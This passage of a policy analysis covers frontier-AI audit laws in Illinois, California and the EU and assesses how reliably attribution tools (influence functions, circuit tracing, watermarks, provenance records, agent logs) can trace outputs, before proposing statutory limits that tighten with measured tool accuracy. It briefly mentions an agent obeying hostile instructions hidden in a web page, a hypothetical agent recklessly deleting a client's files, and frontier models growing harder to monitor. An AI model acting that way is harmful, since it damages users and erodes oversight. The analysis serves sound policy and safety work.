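In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. The Act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), compared with 15 days in California.

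The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Each must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Illinois therefore mandates external audits with at least partly public results, the part of the design that most other AI laws lack.

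An Illinois audit, however, will largely check whether a company has kept its own promises, because the Act's central duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily, while one with strict internal limits might fail. Under the four-part design, auditors would measure every company against the same number, so the results would be comparable and a formula could use them, whereas it could not use a bare finding of "compliant".

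The penalties are also modest. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers, so public embarrassment may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

California considered requiring AI audits but dropped the requirement. An Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 describes a version that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. The delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has allowed two years less, and the supply of auditors is still a concern there.

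Other states are working on the supply of auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, describes two California acts of 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study a licensing system and recommend a law. California's registry is not due until 2029, and developers in Illinois will have to commission their first audits before that deadline.

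Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), a technology vendor's guide, gives January 2029 as the date for the state's first annual report on safety incidents and developments. Anyone reviewing the Illinois rules much before then would have little local evidence to use.

### The White House accord and the December bills

Federal audit commitments are voluntary so far. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that, according to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before they know the standards for the controls those auditors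 may have to examine.

California's legislators introduced two more ambitious bills on 8 December. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would place independent safety auditors inside the companies building the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model can quickly make an audit's conclusion misleading. A permanent on-site auditor could keep up with such changes, most of which would happen between visits under an annual audit like the one in Illinois.

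The other bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would set numerical limits on covered companies. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two main limits that would start on 1 April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. A company could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier AI research and development. It would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a frontier model before using that model to automate its own research. Both figures are still blank. Both limits would apply to developers that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months. If the bill took effect, California would have two compute thresholds in force, one ten times the other.

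The percentage and the waiting period are performance thresholds, unlike the compute thresholds in the enacted laws. From July 2027, the bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of computing power for safety, so an agency could add new limits within months of the first ones taking effect. As Lifland and colleagues describe the bill, companies would have to publish reports on their models' capabilities and their use of computing power, but independent verification would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no auditing power until then. Each developer could choose how to count its operations, and one with several kinds of chips could pick the method that made its research share look smallest.

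Lifland and colleagues also object to the exemption for models under 10^25 FLOP. They think companies could do their research with newly trained smaller models, which are probably already better than the older, larger models that a delay of several months would allow. The scope threshold would then undermine the performance thresholds before a two-year review could fix the problem. They would prefer to remove or revise the exemption.

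### The missing link to attribution tools

No law, code or bill described here makes a threshold depend on how well attribution tools work. The closest is Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. The marking must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

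This duty sets no numeric threshold, and it can become stricter or looser without a new vote as technology and costs change. If a watermark that survives cropping and compression becomes cheap and widely available, a provider with a fragile one will find it harder to argue that its marking is good enough. But if people discover an easy way to strip watermarks and providers have no feasible defence, the law will require less of them.

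Without a number, though, nobody can say exactly when the duty has changed. A provider may learn that its marking is outdated only when a regulator challenges it, and regulators could disagree about what counts as state of the art. A numerical limit would be clearer but would need a dependable test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Article 50(2) also requires less than the image-generator example at the start, because a mark need only show that a picture is artificial, not which system made it.

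California's SB 27 would need attribution tools for another reason. To enforce its waiting period, an investigator would have to establish which version of a model wrote a piece of research code, and whether that code materially improved a later training process. The investigator might be able to answer the first question from logs, if the company kept them honestly. The second is much harder, since hundreds of people and agents may contribute to one training process. Lifland and colleagues like the definition of the delay but find it somewhat vague, and think it may need to be more specific to be enforceable.

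The EU could introduce a traceability limit without amending the AI Act. Under Article 50(7), the Commission encourages codes of practice on marking and detection and assesses whether following them is enough to comply. If it finds a code inadequate, it can adopt common rules that bind every provider. Those rules could plausibly cap the share of outputs that a standard detector fails to recognise. The Act does not require the Commission to choose a number, revise it every two years or have outsiders test it, so these requirements would apply only if the Commission wrote them into the rules.

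## What can attribution tools establish today, and how reliably?

Current tools can usually detect a particular watermark in a picture or video, even after ordinary edits. They are much less reliable with AI-generated text, and they can't yet reliably identify which training data or internal parts of a large model produced an answer. After an incident, investigators also often need records that somebody else holds.

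### Tracing an answer to training data

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if its developers removed one training example and trained it again. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, give the standard score for training example i as

score(i) = ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i, and f measures the behaviour under study, such as the model's error on a particular answer. The gradient ∇ lists how much a quantity changes when each model parameter changes slightly. ∇ℓᵢ shows which parameters the example affected, and ∇f shows which parameters the answer depends on. The matrix H describes how the average training error curves around the finished model. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the rest of the data constrain the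 parameters less. A large positive score means that the model should be worse at producing that answer if trained without the example.

Researchers check such estimates by retraining. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data and add up the influence scores in each to predict how a model trained on it would behave. They then train those models and compare the predicted ranking with the actual one. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 is no better than guessing. This takes a lot of computing. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) used 100 subsets, each with half the data, and trained a model from scratch on every one.

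The best result of 2025 came from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which replaced the usual approximations with an exact calculation that works backwards through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on Gemma-2B, a small language model, by removing random sets of 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data. The method's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while earlier methods did no better than chance. To get this accuracy, they held everything else about the training fixed, including the order of the data.

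The exact method needs a separate pass back through the whole training run for every output under study (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*). One pass takes about as much compute as the training itself, so tracing 1,000 answers would take roughly as much as training the model 1,000 more times. Chen and colleagues get useful estimates from fewer passes by combining several outputs in each, and they have tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters.

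The method also fails over long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they traced an 86-million-parameter model through all 30,518 steps of its training, a running quantity in the calculation grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent a step, enough to multiply it by more than 10^50 over the full run, and 44.7 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the quantity produced finite scores, but their agreement with retraining was hardly better than chance, at 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. Over windows of 100 steps in a slightly larger model, the same method's agreement with retraining was between 0.86 and 0.99.

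Fine-tuning is short, which may be why the 2025 result looked so good. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from the much longer pretraining stage, where the MathaMAGICal result is discouraging. Lee and colleagues also found that rankings of individual passages were barely correlated (0.09 at most) when they repeated the training with a different random seed. Patterns for whole families of data, such as worked examples, did persist. It is therefore much safer to claim that worked examples matter a lot for a model's arithmetic than to claim that one particular passage does.

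### Repetition, cost and secrecy

Real training data repeat the same fact many times, which makes it harder to trace. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught it each one. They measured the share of those documents that each method ranked at the top. TRAK, a widely used method, found about 90 per cent of them with one document per fact, but fewer than 10 per cent with 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero, while an ordinary keyword search did well throughout.

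Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two design choices. Standard methods average over every word of a document, although only a few words carry the fact. They also use a measure of error that shrinks a word's gradient by a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. If the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the key word with 99 per cent confidence, that word counts for only a hundredth of what it otherwise would. Correcting both raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On an older benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Its factual accuracy fell by 40 per cent with the corrected error measure and by 8 per cent without it, so the corrected ranking had found documents that mattered far more.

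*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier research in which the passages that most influenced a model's answer did not always state the fact in question, although this mismatch narrowed in larger models. A law that requires companies to trace an answer to its "source" would have to specify whether "source" means the text that states the fact or the text that changed the model.

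Storage used to rule out such tracing for large models, but progress has been quick. Heo and colleagues report that for a model with 32 billion parameters, the gradient of a single training example takes up 62.4 gigabytes, so a million examples would need about 62 million gigabytes. Their compressed version takes about 116 kilobytes per example, or 116 gigabytes for a million. One modern chip can process an example in about a quarter of a second, so a million would take about three days.

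Nobody has checked those compressed scores at full size by retraining, because retraining a 32-billion-parameter model many times would cost too much. The evidence that attribution works on the models regulators care about most is therefore indirect. Heo and colleagues instead measured how closely the scores' rankings agreed with those of EK-FAC. This is a reasonable substitute because, on the much smaller GPT-2, closer agreement with EK-FAC usually went with better predictions of retraining results. But EK-FAC is itself one of the methods that lost accuracy in the repeated-facts test.

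Image generators have the same difficulty. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) started from an accurate method that takes two hours to trace one picture through 100,000 training images. They trained a search system to imitate it in seconds. They confirmed by retraining that the system worked on a model trained on that many images, but retraining Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was too expensive.

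Outsiders also can't trace an answer to training data they have never seen. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "still largely unsolved" and notes that commercial services do not disclose their training data. The EU's mandatory public summaries of that data would not be enough, because calculating influence scores requires the examples themselves.

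### Tracing an answer to parts of the model

In circuit tracing, researchers try to explain a model's answer by following the computation inside the model. The model's neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so researchers first train a substitute for one type of layer, called a transcoder. It does nearly the same calculation as the original layer using a small number of active "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea.

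For a given prompt, researchers replace the original layers with the transcoders and add an error term for whatever the transcoders get wrong. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the result behaves exactly like the original model, but only on that prompt. The researchers then freeze the remaining non-linear parts at their values on that prompt. Every effect becomes a simple sum, so they can calculate how much each feature contributed to each later feature and to the final word. The map of these contributions, called an attribution graph, can have thousands of nodes, so software removes the weak links. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts then worked out the final circuit from what was left.

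The completeness score is one measure of accuracy. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it as the share of the influence on each node that comes from readable features rather than error terms, averaged over the graph with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the answer. A node scores 0.8 if 80 per cent of the influence on it comes from features. On 100 test prompts, the paper's new transcoder design raised completeness by 0.008 over a standard one. A high score means that most of the computation passed through parts that people can inspect, though they may still interpret those parts incorrectly.

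Anthropic's researchers reported in their 2025 circuit-tracing work that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They were specialists working on their own company's model, and they judged what counted as satisfying.

Few auditors would have the same access. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and internal activity (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*), which the leading developers keep private. An auditor might instead study an open model and apply the findings to a closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this approach on eleven models. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time to see which ones the answer depended on. For a typical pair of models, one model's confidence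 in its answers accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other's, but the figure for the effects of removing sentences was only 45 per cent. Two models can therefore agree on an answer for quite different reasons, and an open model is a weak guide to why a closed one behaved as it did.

### Whether two analysts would agree

An explanation is of little use as evidence if a second competent analyst would have reached a different one. This matters for the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the systems' general logic in technical documents, because circuits are an obvious source for such a description. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often explanations differ in this way for one small model, GPT-2 small, on one well-studied task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with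 the right name.

Before software can find the circuit for this task, the analyst must choose, among other things, how to switch off a component, how to measure the effect and how strong a connection must be to count. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options from published software, and set the plan in advance. That gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard statement about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and how widely it was spread.

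The flip rate is the chance that two different analyses yield different statements. If N analyses produce a statement and n_c of them give statement c, it is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

The result was 73.2 per cent. The most common conclusion, reached in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour was spread widely and mainly in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5 per cent, was that it was in a few components, mainly in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a company be allowed to file an explanation only if at least 80 per cent of defensible analyses support it, and the most common conclusion here had about half that support.

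Even when every analyst used the same measure of effect, the choice that mattered most, the flip rate was 59.4 per cent. Mahale then dropped the size of the circuit from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, which lowered the rate to 27.1 per cent. Randomly drawn circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2 per cent of the time, so the method does find something real. But a typical pair of the circuits it found shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

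A regulator could make every analyst agree by prescribing all seven choices, but that agreement would not be evidence that the explanation was right. These numbers also may not generalise far. More than half of the planned analyses produced no circuit, and 52 per cent of those that did used the same measure of effect. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, and the software Mahale used finds circuits in a different way from attribution graphs. Mahale has planned a test on a second model.

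*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes another disagreement, in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found both partly correct, but their methods had differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines and a public platform where researchers would keep criticising and repeating one another's experiments after publication.

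### A mathematical limit on ranking causes

Some disagreement would remain even with perfect software. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved this for feature rankings, which list the inputs to a model in order of importance. Banks use them to explain why a model refused somebody a loan. The theorem covers inputs that are correlated with one another, and it shows that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

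- faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually does
- stable, meaning that it stays the same when the developer retrains the model
- complete, meaning that it puts every input in order

A ranking of features can't be faithful, stable and complete when two features carry nearly the same information. Suppose income and debt ratio are two such features of a borrower. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another run on the same data produces an equally good model that relies more on debt ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and debt ratio first for the other, so it can't be stable. The only way to avoid this is to rank the two as tied, and then the ranking is no longer complete.

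Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They recommend training at least 25 models and averaging the rankings, which reduces reversals to below 1 per cent and ranks interchangeable inputs as tied. This takes little compute for a credit model but is infeasible for a frontier language model.

The theorem doesn't prevent an auditor from describing one finished model accurately, but the description may no longer hold after the developer retrains the model. An audit might find that a lender's model relies mainly on income, and after a routine update with the same data, a second audit might find that it relies mainly on debt, even though neither auditor made a mistake and the lender's policy didn't change. In the MathaMAGICal experiment, passage rankings changed with the random seed, which shows much the same instability in language models.

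### Identifying the system that made an output

Watermarks are the easiest of these tools to test, because the tester makes the samples. For text, the generator uses a secret key to favour some plausible words over others. Someone with the key can then check whether those words appear more often than chance would explain. For images and video, a second program hides a string of bits in the pixels and a detector tries to read it back.

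In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested four systems from Google and Meta. They generated five outputs of each type and altered each one in two ways.

| Output | Watermark | Edits | Unedited outputs detected | Edited outputs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SynthID-Text | Paraphrase, summary | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Audio | AudioSeal | Changed speed, added noise | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
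| Images | PixelSeal | JPEG compression, added noise | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Video | VideoSeal | Changed speed, added noise | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

A miss rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked outputs that the detector wrongly flags, because a detector that flagged everything would never miss. For images and video, Nemecek and colleagues set the false-positive rate below 1 per cent. The hidden string has 256 bits, and an unmarked picture should match about half of them by chance. The detector requires at least 148 matching bits (57.8 per cent), which an unmarked picture would reach by chance about 0.7 per cent of the time. At that setting, the two visual watermarks missed 1 of 20 edited outputs. Because the sample is small, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent.

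The text result is worse, but the test was also harsher. Another model, GPT-4o, rewrote or summarised every passage, so the edited words were GPT-4o's, and a watermark in Google's choice of words was unlikely to survive. Still, people do paraphrase AI text this way, and the margins were thin even before editing. The unedited passages scored between 0.505 and 0.527, against a threshold of 0.52.

A watermark also identifies a system only to someone who can run the right detector. Google's text detector needs the settings used during generation, which are available only on application for Google's deployed models. OpenAI introduced a text watermark in 2026, but it is limited to the EU or users who opt in, and access to its detector also requires an application. Watermarks can also lead to false accusations, because someone who learns how a mark works may be able to forge it on other material.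 No agreed standard defines how much editing a watermark must survive. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content does not name a technique, because no single one is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable enough.

To make a signed provenance record, the software that creates a picture attaches a note of its origin, computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs both with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. A valid signature is very strong evidence, unless someone has stolen the key. An investigator can conclude almost nothing from a missing record, because a screenshot doesn't copy the record and many websites strip it out. Nemecek and colleagues quote industry representatives who said in hearings on a California bill that provenance data "may degrade or be lost for benign technical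 reasons". How often such records fail therefore depends mostly on the websites and apps that handle a file after it is created.

Detectors that don't need a mark look for statistical signs of machine writing or image generation, and can be accurate in favourable conditions. The developers of the text detector Binoculars reported in 2024 that it caught more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT samples while wrongly flagging 0.01 per cent of human texts. At that false-positive rate, a website that checked a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 100 of them, compared with 10,000 at a rate of 1 per cent. Paraphrasing and unfamiliar models make such detectors less accurate. Most of them also can't identify which system wrote a text, which is the purpose of fingerprinting.

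### Establishing who caused an incident

After an AI agent causes harm, investigators depend heavily on the hosting company's logs. A full log records the account, the version of the model, the instructions it received, the tools it used and the time of each action.

But the company that keeps the log may be the one under investigation, and it may delete records after a few weeks. A log also covers only the company's own systems, so investigators may have to combine records from both sides, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in.

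An agent identifier is a credential that the agent presents when it visits a website or makes a payment. If it is signed, it shows that whoever controls the key sent the request, but not that the owner wanted the action. A thief may have copied the key, or the agent may have followed hostile instructions hidden in a web page. Someone who plans harm can also omit the identifier, unless websites refuse agents without one.

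Even a perfect record may not settle who is responsible. Suppose a user tells an agent to free up some disk space and it deletes a client's files. The log shows that the user gave a vague instruction, the developer's model chose a reckless way to follow it, and the host had given the agent permission to delete files. Investigators could learn more by running the agent again from the same starting point. If it deletes the files in 18 of 20 repeats, but in only 1 of 20 when the instruction is more precise, the vague wording clearly mattered. This resembles the retraining test for data attribution but takes far less compute. It works only if investigators can reconstruct the situation, including any websites the agent visited. Even then, a court would have to decide whether the user should have known better.

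Only staged incidents could give a miss rate for such investigations, because nobody knows the right answer for a real incident that remains untraced.

### Whether the tools are improving steadily

Attribution tools are improving in jumps and at very different speeds. In data attribution, one new method raised the correlation with retraining for a fine-tuned language model from about chance to 0.97. Changing how existing methods measured error then made TRAK's rankings nearly five times as effective on an established benchmark. In circuit tracing, a new design improved completeness by less than one percentage point.

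Measured accuracy also depends heavily on the test. TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents or fewer than 10 per cent, depending only on how often the training data repeated each fact. The exact method looked almost solved in 2025, but a year later it proved close to useless in a harder, more realistic test on full training runs.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Most of the retraining tests used models with between 86 million and a few billion parameters, and the multiplicity experiment used one from 2019. A method can improve every year on models like these while its ability to explain the newest models stays the same or falls. Anyone linking a rule to the progress of attribution tools therefore has to choose between measuring that progress on a fixed set of old models, which makes the years comparable,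 and on current models, which are the ones the rule is about.

### The argument that the science is too immature

Dario Amodei made the best-known case against mandating such tools in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants much more interpretability research, but he argued that governments should not yet require companies to examine their models' internals, because the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should ask for. He preferred requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability when they test their models.

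Other researchers shared his view of the field at the time. The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions, concluded that the field still had far to go before it made satisfactory progress towards most of its goals.

Results since then mostly support Amodei on internal explanations. In 2026 Orgad and colleagues found that the field still lacked agreed standards, and that many studies used simplified tasks and small models. The 73.2 per cent flip rate is more direct evidence, because it means that if a law only required companies to file a circuit-based explanation, a company could run many defensible analyses and submit the one it liked best.

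The methods can still be useful to companies. Orgad and colleagues mention that Anthropic analysed Claude's internal activity during a safety audit. A developer looking for problems can use a method that works only some of the time, because other tests can check doubtful leads, but a legal duty requires a method that gives the same answer whoever applies it.

Amodei's objection was about interpretability, and it is much weaker for image and video watermarks. A law could already specify a detection rate for these watermarks, at a stated false-positive rate and after a stated list of edits, but there is still no official test with far more than five samples. Text watermarks are harder to regulate because a company could comply in good faith and still lose the mark as soon as somebody paraphrased the output.

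Mahale's work also partly answers Amodei's question about what a law on interpretability could require. A regulator could require a company to list the defensible ways of analysing its model, run them and report how many agree. The regulator would not need to decide which explanation of the model is correct. The circuits in GPT-2 small would fail that test today, but a company could know in advance what it had to show.

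## How could a limit tighten as measurement improves?

A limit can tighten as measurement improves if the statute ties it to the measured error of a particular tool. In the image-generator example, the limit cannot go below the detector's miss rate, because even a company that marked every picture would then fail.

### From a test result to a legal limit

The procedure would have five steps:

1. The regulator chooses a reference tool and a test set. It specifies the kinds of output, the edits that a mark must survive and the highest acceptable false-positive rate.
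2. An independent body, such as a national standards institute, runs the tool on marked outputs whose origin it knows and publishes the miss rate.
3. A formula in the statute turns the miss rate into a new limit.
4. The regulator announces the limit and gives companies a fixed period to prepare.
5. Auditors test each company with the same tool and the same edits, and the regulator penalises companies that exceed the limit.

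Most of the judgement goes into the first step, because gentle edits make any tool look good. The second step needs a body that neither sells the tool nor has to meet the limit. The formula itself can be short:

new limit = max(G, c × m)

Here m is the measured miss rate, c is a multiplier greater than 1, and G is the long-term goal, below which the limit never falls. This is a two-way rule, since the limit rises again if m does. A one-way rule also takes the old limit into account:

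new limit = max(G, min(old limit, c × m))

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The limit on untraceable outputs starts at 20 per cent, the goal is 1 per cent and the multiplier is 1.5. The tool improves between the first two reviews, but then new models appear whose outputs are harder to trace.

| Review | Measured miss rate | Limit under a two-way rule | Limit under a one-way rule |
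|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 20% | 20% |
| First | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Second | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Third, after models change | 8% | 12% | 6% |

After the third review, the one-way limit is stricter than the tool can verify. A company that marked every output would still appear to leave 8 per cent untraceable, because the tool misses that many. The regulator would have to penalise every company or stop enforcing the limit.

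The two-way rule avoids this, but it also relaxes what companies themselves have to do. If a company fails to mark a share u of its outputs, and false positives are rare enough to ignore, auditors will measure

untraceable share = u + (1 − u) × m

With a miss rate of 4 per cent and a limit of 6 per cent, the company can leave about 2.1 per cent of its outputs unmarked. When the miss rate rises to 8 per cent and the limit to 12, that allowance roughly doubles, to 4.3 per cent, although marking a picture has not become harder. Adding a fixed margin to the miss rate would work better than multiplying it. A margin of two percentage points would give limits of 12, 6 and 10 per cent at the three reviews and keep the allowance at 2.1 or 2.2 per cent.

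Sampling error affects the limit too. If the true miss rate is 4 per cent and the independent body tests 1,000 outputs, the measured rate will usually be between 2.8 and 5.2 per cent, so the limit could be between 4.2 and 7.8 per cent. With 10,000 outputs, the limit's range narrows to between 5.4 and 6.6 per cent. The test of visual watermarks by Nemecek and colleagues, with 20 edited outputs, would be too small to set a limit, because its confidence interval would allow any value from the 1 per cent floor to about 37 per cent.

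Under a one-way rule, a measured miss rate that is low by chance can tighten the limit permanently. Suppose the tool never changes and its true miss rate stays at 4 per cent. Over ten reviews with 1,000 outputs each, the lowest measured rate would be about 3.05 per cent on average, and the limit would drift down to about 4.6 per cent without any technical progress. A formula could prevent most of this drift by using the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the central estimate. A small test would then produce a looser limit, which would give the regulator a reason to pay for a larger test.

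### Why the tool must be fixed before certification

If the law didn't name a tool, a company could choose the one that made its model look best, as it could with circuit-based explanations. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. Elangovan and Ting trained three image models to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis, and all three were very accurate. They then used two attribution methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to highlight the parts of each X-ray that a model relied on, and measured how much the highlighted area moved during the last stage of training. Their main score is the area highlighted both before and after that stage, divided by the area highlighted at either time, so 1 means no change.

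On 2,430 X-rays that every model classified correctly at both stages, InceptionV3 had the best score with LayerCAM, 0.777, ahead of DenseNet201 at 0.699. Grad-CAM++ reversed the order, with 0.643 for InceptionV3 and 0.690 for DenseNet201. If a regulator required a score of at least 0.65, InceptionV3 would pass with LayerCAM but fail with Grad-CAM++.

Elangovan and Ting therefore want makers of medical AI to name the attribution method when they apply for approval. Regulators would later check that the product still used that method, and changing it would require a new validation. The experiment covers only three models of an older type and two closely related methods, but a single reversal is enough to show that a limit on explanation quality is ambiguous until the law names the method.

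The design depends on better tools, so the tool would stay the same between reviews and be replaced only at a review. The independent body would then run the old and new tools on the same outputs and recalculate the limit before companies had to use the new one.

Replacing the tool without recalculating the limit would loosen the rule. Suppose a new tool misses 2 per cent instead of 4 and the limit stays at 6. The company can now leave about 4.1 per cent of its outputs unmarked, up from 2.1, because the tool's misses use up less of the limit. This is a strong argument against a static limit on untraceable outputs if auditors can use the latest tool, since each improvement would let companies leave more outputs unmarked. A static rule can avoid this by permanently specifying one tool, but auditors would then have to keep using it after it became outdated.

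The same difficulty affects the thresholds that AI companies set for dangerous capabilities. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that companies often use private tests, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. They propose a shared measurement procedure and a common minimum standard that companies could exceed.

They also tried to calculate such minimums. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and described many of their other inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. An automatic formula would be a bad idea in either case. The uncertainty in the cybercrime figure alone could make the result vary tenfold before anyone had measured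 a model, so the law should let the regulator stop at the first step if no adequate test exists.

### Explanations that cannot exist

For some explanation requirements, no future tool could succeed. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that tries to give the same outputs. The complexity of g is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that calculates it. For a permitted error δ, Rao defines κ(δ) as the smallest complexity that any explanation of f needs to stay within that error. If a law demands an explanation of at most k bits with an error of at most δ, compliance is impossible whenever

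k < κ(δ)

A counting argument shows why such cases must exist. There are at most 2,047 programs of 10 bits or fewer, so they can describe at most 2,047 models. But there are 2^20, or more than a million, possible models that answer yes or no to each of 20 inputs. Nearly all of them therefore have no exact explanation that short. Rao proves more generally that any explanation much simpler than the model must disagree with it on some inputs.

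Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. Regulators could limit model complexity, accept a stated amount of error, or give up on understandable explanations. Rao recommends that laws specify both the maximum complexity and the maximum error, and that regulators check whether a requirement is feasible before imposing it. A single industry-wide standard must be feasible for every model it covers, which is less likely the more the models vary.

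The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it may sound. It doesn't rule out an explanation that disagrees with the model on one input in a billion, which would satisfy most regulators. Rao also shows that explanations can be much simpler if they only have to cover one region of inputs, or if real inputs follow simple patterns. For smooth models, the complexity needed grows roughly as (1/δ)^d, where δ is the error and d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs really vary. With an error of 0.1, this is 10^10 for ten dimensions and 10^1000 for a thousand. A bank explaining one loan decision has a far easier task than a developer explaining everything a language model might do.

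A regulator also cannot calculate exactly where the impossible region begins, because no general procedure can compute this kind of complexity exactly. The sensible response is to base the goal G on what some tool has already achieved in a test, and never to write "full explainability" or zero error into a statute. A one-way rule is especially risky for explanations, because the lowest achievable error for an explanation of fixed length may rise as models become more complex. The limit on untraceable pictures can still be low, because a watermark detector does not have to explain how the model works.

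### Drinking-water limits set by laboratory precision

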